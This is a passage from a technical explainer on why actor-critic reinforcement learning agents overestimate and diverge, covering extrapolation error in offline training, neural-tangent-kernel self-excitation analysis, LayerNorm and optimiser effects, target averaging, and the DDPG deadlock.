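A replay buffer can take a long time to reach these shares. Suppose the agent takes action 0 for its first 10,000 steps, and then the actor jumps to 0.5 and stays there. The share of data at 0.5 passes 0.61 after about 15,600 more steps. If the buffer instead holds a million old transitions and discards the oldest as new ones arrive, this takes about 610,000 steps.

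How large the error grows before enough new data arrives depends on how often the critic trains. In the case with 10,000 old steps, starting from $w=10$ makes the critic's first estimate for 0.5 equal to 15. If the critic refits its labels once every 1,000 new steps, the estimate peaks at 77 after about 18,000 steps and is still 64 after 30,000. If it refits 20 times every 1,000 steps, the estimate passes 100 billion before it starts to fall. Both critics receive the same data at the same time, but the second has 20 times as many rounds to amplify its error before enough corrections arrive. A high update-to-data (UTD) ratio can cause the same kind of error growth.

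A moving actor can also leave the region where data have corrected the critic. With all the data at action 0.5, the weight settles at 6.67 and the estimate there is exactly right. But the critic's estimates still increase with the action, reaching 13.3 at action 1. If the actor moves to 1, new data bring that estimate down to 10, but the estimate for action 1.5 is then 12.5. In this case, the overestimation returns with every move but doesn't accumulate.

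The thresholds of 0.61 and 0.36 come from a critic with a single weight, where raising one estimate raises the others. If the critic were a table with a separate number for each action, any share above zero would eventually bring the estimate at the actor's action to 10. A neural network can adjust its estimates more independently than the one-weight critic, but less independently than a table.

### When the new label is wrong too

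Correction is also easier in the one-state example because the actor's action leads back to the same state and the same action, so new data on that action test the same estimate that appears in the label. In most tasks, the label depends on the critic's estimate at a different state.

Suppose a torque on the pendulum earns the expected reward of −2 but leaves the rod in a position whose value the critic overestimates. The label for that torque is then too high as well. The agent can apply the torque many times without correcting the torque's estimated value, until the critic learns what happens later in the swing.

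In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call the correction of errors by newly collected data "corrective feedback", and argue that methods with bootstrapping often lack it. They illustrate this with a tree of seven states. The agent starts at the top, goes left or right at each branch, and earns a reward only at the bottom. It passes through the top state in every episode but reaches each bottom state less often. The critic therefore trains most on the top state, whose training target depends on the estimates for lower states that it has had the least chance to correct. If states also share features, an update to one can make a correct estimate at another wrong.

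For a family of larger tasks, the number of updates Q-learning needs can provably grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the critic's features can represent the best possible values almost perfectly, and it holds whether the data come from the latest policy or from a replay buffer.

They also tested the algorithm on small tasks in which it had every possible transition, so no data were missing and only how often it trained on each transition varied. In one run, the critic's error tended to increase for long periods in the states the current policy visited most. When the labels were true values instead of bootstrapped ones, the error in visited states fell until the critic had converged.

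These tests used Q-learning, which has no separate actor, and they measured the absolute distance from the best possible values, so they don't show how much of the error was overestimation. But they suggest that visiting a state isn't enough to correct its value. New data reliably correct an estimate only when the estimates of later states used in its label are also correct.

### Three DDPG experiments without correction

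To see what happens when an agent can't test its own choices, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on data that another agent had collected. They expected the critic to make errors at state-action pairs that are rare or absent in the data, and they called this *extrapolation error*. The error enters the training targets whenever the actor picks such an action at the next state.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" lists three causes of extrapolation error in the critic's estimate for a state-action pair. There may be no data near the pair, or too few samples to average out the environment's randomness. Training also gives most weight to pairs that are common in the data, even if the current policy rarely visits them. The resulting estimates can be too high or too low, but an actor that looks for high estimates will tend to find the ones that are too high.

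They ran three experiments on Hopper, and repeated them on other simulated robots. In each one, a new DDPG agent learned without ever acting in the environment, except when the researchers evaluated it:

- *Final buffer.* A first DDPG agent trained for a million steps with a lot of exploration noise (a setting of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.1). The new agent then learned from everything the first had recorded.
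- *Concurrent.* Two DDPG agents trained side by side for a million steps. Only one of them acted, with the usual noise, and both learned from the buffer it filled.
- *Imitation.* A fully trained DDPG agent recorded a million transitions of expert behaviour, and the new agent learned from these.

In all three experiments, the agents that didn't act performed much worse than the ones that had collected the data. Their value estimates were unstable or diverged, and the true values, measured by rollouts, were much lower. In the imitation experiment, the new agent learned only from an expert's good behaviour, but it soon began to prefer actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew rapidly.

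The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same data. The data were clearly adequate, since the acting agent learned from them and its value estimates stayed stable. The other agent did worse in every trial. Both actors shifted towards actions their critics overrated, and both critics bootstrapped on their actors' choices. But only the acting agent tried its choices in the environment, so only its errors regularly produced data that could correct them.

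The two agents began with different random weights, which gave their critics different errors. Suppose the acting agent's critic overrates leaning forward and the other agent's critic overrates leaning back. The acting agent leans forward, falls, and records the result. Both critics can learn from this fall, but neither gets much evidence about leaning back.

But the acting agent has a second advantage, which is that its buffer contains many of its own actions, so its policy would be easier to evaluate even if it stopped learning. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of correction from the error that arises even when the policy is fixed. A useful control would be a second critic that learns from the same buffer but bootstraps on the acting agent's choices. Ostrovski and colleagues did this in Atari, and the overestimation disappeared. The same result with DDPG would confirm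 that the problem lies in the passive actor's untested choices, but it wouldn't show whether those choices have to keep changing.

DDPG can sometimes learn without new data. In a separate test, Fujimoto and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of random actions on the pendulum task and on a two-jointed reaching arm. DDPG learned both tasks from these recordings alone. In such small tasks, random actions cover nearly everything the actor might choose, so the recordings already contain the data needed to correct the critic's errors.

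### An offline agent that beat its data

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020) repeated the final buffer experiment on three MuJoCo tasks, this time training both TD3 and DDPG on the recorded data. Offline TD3 did much better than offline DDPG and outperformed the DDPG agent that had collected the data. It roughly matched BCQ, an algorithm Fujimoto and colleagues had designed for offline training that keeps the actor close to the recorded actions.

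A lack of new data doesn't make failure inevitable, even for an actor that is free to choose any action. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that extrapolation error may prevent only weaker algorithms, such as DDPG, from learning from diverse data. TD3 computes its targets using the lower of two value estimates and slightly varied actions, which makes it harder for one overrated action to inflate those targets. This is consistent with the feedback loop, because weakening the link between an error and the next target can make up for missing corrections.

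Their result has several limits. The final buffer was the most varied of the three datasets, and they didn't repeat the concurrent or imitation experiments. They also gave offline TD3 a learning rate of 0.0005, half of DDPG's 0.001, so its better targets may not explain the whole difference. Offline TD3 beat the average return of the recorded episodes, which included early attempts and heavy exploration noise. They compared only returns, so offline TD3 may still have overestimated values.

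"An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning" found that the amount of data and the details of the algorithm both strongly affected how well agents learned Atari games from recorded data. The researchers recorded the entire training of DQN agents on 60 games, about 50 million transitions per run, and trained new agents on the recordings. On a scale where the fully trained online agent scores 100%, offline DQN had a median of 83%. Replacing its optimiser with Adam raised this to 112%. Changing the optimiser adds no information about untried actions, so the lack of fresh data to correct errors can't have been the only reason for the lower score.

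With a random 10% of the data, two stronger offline algorithms still came close to the online agent on most of the five games tested. With 1%, or about 500,000 transitions, their performance dropped sharply, and some training losses diverged. A large enough dataset collected by many different policies can apparently replace much of the correction an agent would get from acting.

### Passive agents with some data of their own

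Ostrovski and colleagues suspected that their passive Atari agents did worse than these offline agents because they learned from a buffer of only a million transitions. But with larger buffers, the passive agents mostly declined more slowly, and still eventually fell well behind the active agents.

Adding the passive agent's own experience worked much better. In this version, both agents played and filled separate buffers, and the passive agent learned from a mixture of both buffers. The gap between the agents shrank considerably when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%.

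These agents have no separate actor, so an overrated action can immediately become their choice. Halfway through training, the passive and active agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games. The buffer filled by the active agent therefore held little data on many of the actions the passive agent preferred.

Two further tests support this explanation. The passive agent did better relative to the active agent when the active agent took more random actions, but it gained little when the game itself sometimes repeated the previous action. Both changes make play more random, but only the first adds untried actions to the data.

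In another test, the passive network learned to copy the active network's estimates for all actions, including those the active agent hadn't taken. This greatly reduced the gap and closed it in some games. The passive agent collected no new data, but it now had a training target for every action it might prefer.

The passive agent performed worse the more updates it made for each update of the active one, so too little training cannot explain the gap. This matches the mixed-data example, where extra rounds did harm as long as the data lacked the necessary corrections.

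Breaking the loop accounts for only part of the benefit of self-generated data. The passive agents still played badly in tests that removed their overestimation, and Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. An agent's own data can stop bootstrapped errors from growing, and can also correct a simple misjudgement about which action is best.

### Generated data at the actor's current actions

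Even an online agent's buffer lacks the current actor's actions in states that only older policies visited. MAD-TD, a method by Voelcker and colleagues that builds on TD3, fills this gap with a learned model of the environment. For 5% of the transitions in each batch, it keeps the recorded state, substitutes the current actor's action, and uses the model to predict the reward and the next state.

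Tests on simulated dogs and humanoids, some of the hardest tasks in a standard collection of control problems, compared critics trained with and without generated data. Without it, the critic overestimated early in training, and more so at higher update-to-data (UTD) ratios. New data from the environment kept the estimates from diverging permanently, but the early overestimation took a long time to fade. With generated data, the initial overestimation disappeared in all the hard tasks.

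On the dog tasks, raising the UTD ratio made returns stagnate or fall without generated data, but improve or hold steady with it. The environment supplied new data at the same rate in both cases, so the harm came from training the critic on too little data about the actor's current choices, not from the high UTD ratio itself.

The most informative control kept the generated data but replaced the actor's actions with random ones. At a UTD ratio of 8, performance fell almost to the level reached without generated data. The extra data therefore had to cover the actions that appear in the critic's targets, and adding more data or more variety was not enough.

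In the one-state example, a 5% share would raise the highest stable action only from 0.111 to 0.118. The same share can help more in MAD-TD, partly because a neural critic can correct its estimate near one action with less effect on its estimates for other actions. The generated data also reflect changes in the actor immediately, whereas a replay buffer takes thousands of steps to catch up.

The model also makes errors, and smaller models gave worse results. But the actor's updates follow the critic's slope and aren't optimised to exploit the model's errors, so those errors are less likely to make the actor's choices look better than they are. Voelcker and colleagues use only 5% generated data to keep these errors from dominating training.

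MAD-TD would also help a critic that evaluates a frozen actor whose actions are poorly covered by the data. Only a comparison with such an actor would show how much of the benefit comes from breaking the loop.

### Whether newer data are always better

Discarding old data can hurt learning, even if those data delay correction. In *DisCor*'s small tasks, training only on the latest policy's data settled on poor solutions more often than training from a replay buffer. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a trade-off for a critic that evaluates one fixed policy. Sampling evenly from the whole buffer gives the best long-run accuracy because it uses the most varied data. Favouring transitions that resemble the current policy's behaviour can bring the critic close to its final answer in fewer updates, but that answer is less accurate. When the actor changes constantly,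 the faster method may still be better, since the policy will have changed before either critic reaches its final answer.

In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) compared new and old data directly. They trained SAC critics on targets that combine several steps of observed rewards with the critic's own estimates. One version used only data the current policy had just collected in many parallel environments. Another drew stretches of past behaviour from a replay buffer, without correcting for the fact that older policies had chosen the actions.

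The study covered fourteen tasks and about 27,000 training runs with randomly sampled settings. Replay gave better returns, most clearly in continuous control. Older actions bias the targets, but the benefit of reusing data evidently outweighed that harm. The study compared returns, so the critics trained on old data may have overestimated more and still produced better policies. Replay also lets an agent learn from each transition many times, which alone could explain the higher returns.

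## Self-excitation: divergence the critic can sustain alone

A critic's error can grow even when neither the data nor the actor changes. In the one-state example, the critic diverged with the actor frozen at 0.2, because each round of training raised the label by more than the gap between the label and the estimate before that round. Yue and colleagues call this kind of growth *self-excitation* and argue that it is the main cause of divergence in offline training. They add that unfamiliar actions in the critic's targets, the usual explanation, make the estimates diverge only if training on the recorded data raises those actions' values fast enough, which depends on how the critic generalises.

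### How far an update spreads

All of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, so an update at one input also changes the output at others. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures how strongly two inputs are linked in this way. For a critic with weights $\theta$ and two state-action pairs $x$ and $x'$, it is

$$k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta Q(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta Q(x')$$

Each gradient lists how much the estimate changes per unit of change in each weight. The kernel is large when the same weights push both estimates in the same direction. A small gradient step that raises the estimate at $x$ raises the estimate at $x'$ by $k(x',x)/k(x,x)$ times as much. With $k(x,x)=2$ and $k(x',x)=3$, the estimate at $x'$ rises 1.5 times as much, even though the data contain only $x$. For a table with a separate entry for each pair, the kernel between different pairs is zero.

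### The update of the TD error

Let $X$ be the state-action pairs in the dataset, and let $X^*$ be the next states paired with the actions the policy would choose there. Yue and colleagues write the TD error with its sign reversed, as estimate minus target:

$$u=Q(X)-\left(r+\gamma\,Q(X^*)\right)$$

This is a vector with one entry per transition. Write $G(X^*,X)$ for the matrix of kernel values between the pairs in $X^*$ and those in $X$, and $G(X,X)$ for the matrix among the recorded pairs. One gradient step on the squared loss, with learning rate $\eta$, has two effects:

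1. The estimates at the recorded pairs change by $-\eta\,G(X,X)\,u$. This is the intended correction.
2. The estimates at the next pairs change by $-\eta\,G(X^*,X)\,u$, so the targets change by $\gamma$ times that.

Subtracting the change in the targets from the change in the estimates gives

$$u\leftarrow(I+\eta A)\,u,\qquad A=\gamma\,G(X^*,X)-G(X,X)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The result holds for a very small learning rate, a target that uses the live critic, and a policy whose actions stay the same from one step to the next.

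With a single transition, $A$ is the number $\gamma k(x^*,x)-k(x,x)$. Suppose the estimate is 1 below its target, $k(x,x)=1$, $k(x^*,x)=1.2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.1$. One update raises the estimate by 0.1 and the target by 0.108, so the gap widens to 1.008. These values come from the one-state example with the actor at 0.2. In that example, $A$ becomes positive when the action exceeds $1/9$, the same threshold as before.

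With many transitions, errors can grow even if no transition excites itself. Take two transitions where an update at either one leaves its own target alone but raises the other's target by 1.5 times as much as its own estimate. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1.5\\1.5&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

If both estimates are 1 too low, each gap shrinks by $\eta$ through its own correction and grows by $1.5\eta$ through the other, so it grows by $0.5\eta$ overall. If one estimate is 1 too low and the other 1 too high, both gaps shrink by $2.5\eta$. The numbers 0.5 and −2.5 are the *eigenvalues* of $A$, the rates at which particular patterns of error grow or shrink. In any mixture of the two patterns, the growing one eventually dominates.

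Yue and colleagues proved that, once the policy's actions and the kernel have settled, the error diverges if and only if $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Complex eigenvalues describe errors that oscillate, and the real part gives their growth. They call the largest eigenvalue of $A$ the *self-excite eigenvalue measure*, or SEEM.

The formula also shows why divergence requires several conditions at once. Without bootstrapping, $A$ is just $-G(X,X)$, as in ordinary regression, and has no positive eigenvalues. If the policy's choices closely resemble the recorded pairs, $A$ is roughly $-(1-\gamma)\,G(X,X)$, which also has no positive eigenvalues.

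Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, had already derived a similar linear update, with separate factors for the kernel, the data distribution and the bootstrapped target. They proved that the update converges if each state-action pair's kernel value with itself is large enough compared with its values with all other pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. At $\gamma=0.99$, the weighted values with other pairs can total only about 0.5% of the pair's weighted value with itself. Real networks don't come close to meeting this condition, and many still train well, so it is far stricter than necessary.

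They also described in words the feedback that Yue and colleagues later called self-excitation. To counter it, Achiam and colleagues built an algorithm that cancels the kernel's spillover between the transitions in each batch. It had a DDPG-style actor, one critic and no target network, yet it trained stably on five MuJoCo tasks when the network used sine activations. With the more common ReLU activation, it still diverged occasionally. The algorithm didn't stop the actor from moving towards overrated actions, so the stable training is good evidence that the critic's generalisation matters. The occasional divergence may come from spillover to state-action pairs outside the batch, which the method doesn't cancel.

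### Predicting whether values diverge, and how fast

Yue and colleagues tested their measure on D4RL datasets with a version of TD3 that copied the live critic into the target network at every step and did not penalize actions far from the data. They varied the discount factor, which multiplies the first term of $A$, so raising it should make divergence more likely. The measure did rise with the discount factor, and the runs in which it was positive were the ones whose estimates eventually passed a million. Within individual runs, the estimates stayed stable until the measure surged.

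In one run on a maze task, however, the estimates rose while the raw measure stayed low, and only a version normalised for the overall size of the kernel showed the surge. The measure and the estimates also tended to rise at the same time, so in those runs the measure was more useful for diagnosing divergence than for giving early warning of it.

#### A breakdown at iteration 605

A stricter test of the theory was to predict when a network would fail. Its growth law follows from how ReLU networks scale. If biases are negligible, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output of an $L$-layer network by $c^L$ and its kernel by $c^{2(L-1)}$. Yue and colleagues checked the output scaling on a three-layer critic that had begun to diverge. Multiplying its weights by 10 multiplied its output by 999.78, against a predicted 1,000.

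For a two-layer network, output and kernel both scale with $c^2$, so the kernel grows in proportion to the estimates. Larger estimates therefore grow at a faster percentage rate. If $g$ is the size of the error, its growth per unit of training time is proportional to $g\times g$, and the solution is

$$g(t)=\frac{g(0)}{1-ct}$$

for some positive constant $c$. The inverse, $1/g$, falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a finite time, when the estimate becomes infinite.

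Yue and colleagues tried this on a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane by choosing one of eight small steps. All rewards were zero, so every true value was zero. They trained a two-layer critic on 100 random state-action pairs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. A line fitted to the inverse error from iterations 450 to 500, when extended, reached zero at iteration 605. As training continued, the network's weights and outputs stopped being valid numbers at that iteration.

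The toy agent had no actor network, so this kind of divergence doesn't require a learned actor. But the target still used the highest-rated of the eight actions, so the test removed an actor's gradual updates toward high estimates without removing the selection of high estimates.

#### Cubic growth with Adam

Most agents train with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. When gradients keep growing in one direction, every weight moves by about the learning rate per update, however large the gradients become. The weights then grow linearly with the number of updates $t$, and the output of an $L$-layer network grows like $t^L$. On D4RL tasks, the estimates of three-layer critics grew roughly as $t^3$.

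| Critic and optimiser | Growth of the error | Percentage growth per update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SGD | exponential | constant |
| Two-layer ReLU, SGD | infinite at a finite time | rises |
| Three-layer ReLU, Adam | cubic | falls |

The proof for Adam is less complete than the one for SGD. It assumes that the gradient has aligned with the weights and that the weights grow linearly, then checks that Adam's update rule is consistent with these assumptions. The experiments make them credible, and the slowing percentage growth that Bu and colleagues measured in online SAC is also consistent with linear growth.

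Unlike in the one-state example, the percentage growth in a deep critic trained with SGD can rise after the actor has stopped, because the kernel grows. With Adam, it can fall even while an actor is worsening the divergence. The shape of the growth curve alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the actor is still involved.

### Why the actions settle at the border

The theory describes training only after what Yue and colleagues call a critical point, when the policy's actions stop moving and the kernel changes only in overall size. In theory, a constant kernel requires an infinitely wide network, but in all their locomotion and maze tasks, the kernels of ordinary networks eventually reached a nearly steady pattern.

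When the estimates diverged, the policy's actions settled near the largest the task allows, while those in the dataset were much smaller. In the pendulum task, this would mean applying close to the maximum torque of 2 newton metres in every state.

The likely reason is how ReLU networks extrapolate. Far enough from the origin in any direction, each hidden unit stays either on or off, so the network is a linear function of its input. The output's sensitivity to the weights then grows in proportion to the distance, as does the kernel between a point near the data and a distant one. Most kernels used in statistics shrink with distance instead.

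Yue and colleagues calculated how much an update at one input would change the output elsewhere in a two-layer network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units. An update at (0.1, 0.2) would change the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as at (0.1, 0.2) itself. Training on moderate actions can therefore raise the estimates for extreme actions the most, making them the highest-rated.

Once chosen, extreme actions tend to stay chosen. Yue and colleagues found that each update raised the estimate for the settled action in each state more than for any other action, so it kept the highest estimate. They don't know why training reaches this point. They suspect that the dynamics draw the weights towards a stable direction, but they haven't proved it.

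#### What LayerNorm changes

LayerNorm weakens the link to distant actions. It rescales each hidden layer's signals to a standard mean and spread, so doubling them all leaves the result unchanged. As an input moves further away in a fixed direction, the layer's output therefore approaches a constant instead of growing.

The sensitivity to the first layer's weights stays bounded because the input, which grows with distance, is multiplied by the slope of the normalisation, which shrinks at the same rate. Yue and colleagues showed that in a two-layer network with LayerNorm, the kernel between a given point and any other stays below a fixed limit, however distant the other point is, whereas without LayerNorm it has no limit. In their map of the normalised network, the influence of an update peaked at the reference point and faded with distance.

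A bounded kernel doesn't guarantee that $A$ has no positive eigenvalue, and the paper presents the connection as an intuition rather than a proof. The limit at infinite distance is also weak evidence about what happens within small action ranges. In the map, (4, 4) is about 25 times as far from the origin as the reference point. That gap is much larger than most gaps between recorded actions and the edge of the permitted range.

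A test on a walker2d dataset supports the explanation more directly. With LayerNorm in the critic, the eigenvalue measure stayed low and the estimates were stable. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, had little effect on either. With batch normalisation, the measure was low at first but rose later, and the estimates oscillated.

Stable estimates can still be wrong. Voelcker and colleagues found severe early overestimation in TD3 agents whose critic architecture was already designed to prevent divergence. Limiting how far updates spread stops the error from compounding without limit, but it provides no information about what an untried action is worth.

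### The actor's part in self-excitation

The matrix $A$ depends on both the critic's kernel and the policy's actions, so a positive eigenvalue doesn't show that the critic is the only cause. In the one-state example, the critic becomes unstable only because the actor moves above $1/9$.

In the walker2d test, training the actor to imitate the dataset also kept the measure low, although the critic's architecture was the same. Changing either the critic's generalisation or the actor's distance from the data prevented divergence, so both were necessary for it in that case. Yue and colleagues prefer to change the critic because imitation can limit an agent to poor behaviour, which is a good practical reason but doesn't show that generalisation is the deeper cause.

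Both accounts can be right about different stages of the same run. At first, the actor and critic compound each other's errors as the actor follows the critic's wrong gradient. Later, the actor reaches the limit of its action range and almost stops changing, and the critic diverges through its own updates. The theory's predictions about growth apply only to the second stage, because they assume that the policy's actions have settled. Even if they forecast the divergence exactly, they wouldn't explain how the actions reached the limit.

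Freezing the actor early in one run and at the border in another would help to separate the stages, but Yue and colleagues didn't run this comparison. If the critic diverged only in the second run, that would mean the actor's movement had made it unstable.

### Divergence at high update ratios

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* examines how divergence starts in SAC with its usual safeguards of two critics and slowly updated target networks. It responds to a 2022 finding by Nikishin and colleagues that heavy training on early data can ruin an agent's later learning. They called this the *primacy bias* and attributed it to overfitting.

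To reproduce the problem, the researchers collected 1,000 transitions of random behaviour in a task where a simulated finger spins an object. They then trained the agent for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without new data before resuming normal training. The value estimates started at a reasonable level but later rose drastically, even for the recorded state-action pairs, where an overfitted critic should be accurate. This suggests that the critic failed to fit the values at all.

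More updates on the initial data raised the estimates and made the agent take longer to begin learning. New data could eventually undo the damage, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that the agents had lost the ability to learn. In some runs, however, the estimates fell abruptly from very high to very low, the critic's last hidden layer lost much of its variety, and the agent sometimes never recovered.

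Divergence also occurred in ordinary training. On a humanoid running task with an update-to-data (UTD) ratio of 32, the five SAC runs diverged at different times, some well after the start. In some other tasks, values diverged at a ratio of 1. The researchers therefore conjecture that divergence depends on how well the data cover the possible states and actions, not on the amount of experience.

#### Whether unseen actions are necessary

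In the test described earlier, penalising the actor for leaving the buffer's actions reduced the divergence a lot but didn't remove it. This supports the idea that unfamiliar actions drive most of the growth. The remaining divergence doesn't prove that a critic can diverge on familiar actions alone, because the penalty kept the actor close to the recorded actions without making it copy them exactly. In terms of $A$, moving the policy's actions closer to the data reduces the mismatch between $G(X^*,X)$ and $G(X,X)$, but even a small mismatch can matter when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

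The actor also kept learning in every version of the experiment, so the results don't show how much of the divergence depended on changes in the actor.

#### The optimiser's role

Adam scales each step and also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous steps into the next one. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers repeated the 1,000-transition experiment with two other optimisers. The divergence almost disappeared with SGD plus momentum, but it was even larger than with Adam when they used RMSProp, which has the scaling but no momentum. The scaling therefore seems to be the main problem, although the result depended on the activation function. With ReLU, training with SGD made the actor diverge.

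This doesn't necessarily contradict the growth laws, which describe what happens after divergence has begun. They predict that the estimate then becomes infinite in finite time with SGD but grows only polynomially with Adam. Early on, when gradients are small, SGD takes small steps while Adam moves the weights at nearly full speed. An SGD-trained critic might therefore stay stable throughout a short experiment and still diverge in a longer one.

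Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, offer another explanation. They extended the eigenvalue analysis to Adam by weighting each parameter in the kernel by the step size Adam gives it. Let $S$ be the matrix $A$ with this weighted kernel, and let $\beta$ be the momentum setting, usually 0.9. The error then follows

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\beta\,(u_t-u_{t-1})+\eta(1-\beta)\,S\,u_t$$

The middle term is momentum. For small learning rates, the errors shrink at any momentum if all the eigenvalues of $S$ have negative real parts. Adam's scaling affects the outcome because it changes the kernel and can turn a negative eigenvalue positive. This fits the comparison of optimisers, in which scaling mattered more than momentum.

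The analysis treats Adam's step sizes as constant, so it can show whether a small error will grow but not how far. Qiao and colleagues also designed a version of Adam that keeps the rows or columns of the critic's weight matrices closer to perpendicular, which their theory links to stability. They report that training the critic with it suppressed divergence across a range of offline tasks.

#### Keeping the critic's features small

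*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* counters the divergence by rescaling the output of the critic's last hidden layer to length 1. In the 1,000-transition experiment, this eliminated the divergence, and the estimates settled near 10% of the undiscounted return, about what a discount factor of 0.99 implies for that task. The rescaling may work because only the last layer can now change the size of the output, so multiplying all the weights of a three-layer critic by 10 multiplies its output by 10 instead of about 1,000.

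This didn't solve every problem at high update ratios. At a ratio of 32, periodically resetting only the actor still raised returns. The researchers took this as a sign that the actor has its own training difficulties, which they left for later work.

### Target averaging and new data

The original eigenvalue analysis leaves out target averaging, the slow updating of the target network used by DDPG, TD3 and SAC. Qiao and colleagues added it with a simple correction. If the target network moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the live critic at each update, they multiply the bootstrapping term by $\alpha$:

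$$S_\alpha=\alpha\gamma\,K(X^*,X)-K(X,X)$$

where $K$ is the weighted kernel. In their experiments, this version matched the observed convergence and divergence better than the original.

However, the correction assumes that each movement of the target is $\alpha$ times the live critic's latest step. It ignores the remaining gap between the two, which can change whether the critic is stable. In the one-state example with the actor fixed at 0.2 and $\alpha=0.005$, the formula gives $0.005\times1.08-1\approx-0.995$, which implies stability. But a live critic that fits its labels has a weight of 1 plus 1.08 times the target's weight. For any positive target weight, this is higher than the target's weight, so the target keeps rising. Starting from 10, the target's weight takes about 3,800 updates to reach 92, compared with 20 rounds without averaging, and then continues to grow.

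Averaging has slowed the divergence here but has not prevented it, as van Hasselt and colleagues pointed out for the older two-state example. Slow divergence can look like convergence in a run of limited length, which may be one reason the corrected formula matched the experiments. Qiao and colleagues note that a fuller analysis would also track the gap between the two networks.

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) studies targets that stay fixed for a while and then change all at once. It derives an exact formula for how an infinitely wide network learns from a changing sequence of batches, and learning was stable on a small grid world. While the target is fixed, training is ordinary regression, which explains the stability within each period. Whether errors grow from one period to the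 next depends on how the critic generalises to the next state-action pairs. The study has no separate actor, and its kernel can't grow with the weights, unlike the kernels of the networks that broke down.

New data are harder to include because they change the set of recorded pairs and therefore the matrix $A$. Yue and colleagues restrict their theory to offline training for this reason, but they also tested LayerNorm online. On Hopper and Walker, SAC without target averaging scored close to zero, and adding LayerNorm raised its score to the level of ordinary SAC. This suggests that self-excitation matters online too, at least without a target network to slow it.

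Qiao and colleagues say their analysis would apply to online TD3 and SAC under three conditions: the mix of data in the buffer must change very slowly, the kernel must have settled, and the actor must move much more slowly than the critic. They report that the analysis remained predictive late in online training, when these conditions are most likely to hold. Early in training, the actor may still be moving quickly towards the border, and its effect on the critic's stability is likely to be greatest then.

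## Coupled failures that need no overrating

When an agent improves and then crashes, the critic may not have overrated anything. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two likely causes: a biased critic and policy steps that are too large. An actor and a critic can also harm each other without the loop's first condition, an actor that keeps moving towards overrated actions. They can lock each other in place, pass random disturbances back and forth, or destabilise each other through very large gradients.

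### The DDPG deadlock

Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, built a task simple enough that they could trace any failure. The agent starts at position 0 on a line, and each action moves it up to 0.1 to the left or right. A step that takes it below 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps earn nothing, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can therefore solve the task with a first step of any size to the left.

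With a common type of exploration noise, DDPG succeeded in 94% of runs. This noise is weak at the start of each episode. Replacing it with a rule that picks a random action 10% of the time gives any policy at least a 5% chance of earning the reward on its first step. With this rule, about 1% of 10,000 random seeds still failed after 100,000 training steps.

In all the failed runs, the actor moved right by the full 0.1 in every state. The agent still found rewards through its random actions. After each failed 50-step episode, it trained on 5,000 sampled transitions, and on average more than five of them included the reward.

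#### Why neither network changes

If the actor always moves right, an action is worth 1 if it immediately takes the actor below 0. Any other action is worth 0, because the actor then walks away from the reward. A critic with exactly these values has no error, but the actor can't learn from it which way to change its action. At position 0, the critic's estimate is 1 for every action below 0 and 0 for all others, so the slope at the actor's action of 0.1 is zero.

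The critic's updates do not change it either. Suppose a random action takes the agent from 0.15 to 0.05, where one more step left could earn the reward. The critic's target is $0+\gamma\,Q(0.05,\,0.1)$, which is 0 because the actor would move right from there. Q-learning would instead use the best action at 0.05, making the target $\gamma$, which is commonly set to 0.99.

Matheron and colleagues proved that the updates leave this actor and critic unchanged, whatever transitions the batch contains. They also tested this by letting the optimal policy choose every action after 20,000 steps, and the agents that were already stuck did not recover.

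Both a deadlock and the loop can make an agent fail to learn from good data, but the value estimates behave differently in each. In the imitation experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, DDPG failed to learn from an expert's transitions while its value estimates grew rapidly. In a deadlock, the estimates stop changing and stay close to the returns of the bad policy.

The same problem can arise in any deterministic task where the only rewards come at the end of an episode. If the policy reaches a final reward $r$ after $N$ more steps, the value of the current action is $\gamma^N r$. Because $N$ is a whole number, the value changes only in jumps as the action varies, and its slope is zero between them. The deterministic policy gradient then gives no direction, even with a perfect critic.

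TD3 uses the same kind of actor update and bootstrapped target, so it can get stuck in the same way. The deadlock arises when the critic learns much faster than the actor and settles on the flat values of the current policy. TD3's delayed actor updates could therefore make a deadlock more likely.

#### How the actor gets stuck

To find out why the actor moves right in the first place, the researchers removed the reward, so that every true value was 0, and trained DDPG on random states and actions. The critic's estimates oscillated briefly and settled, but the actor quickly came to output only one extreme action, either 0.1 or −0.1.

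In this early phase, all true values are equal, so any slope in the critic's estimates is an error, and the actor follows it. A deadlock can therefore begin much like the loop. But the critic's error soon stops growing, and Matheron and colleagues conclude that overestimation plays no key role.

An early reward usually prevents the deadlock. In 63% of runs, the agent found the reward within its first 50 steps, and all of these runs succeeded. The success rate was 96% when the agent first found the reward later, and 87% when it had found none in 1,600 steps.

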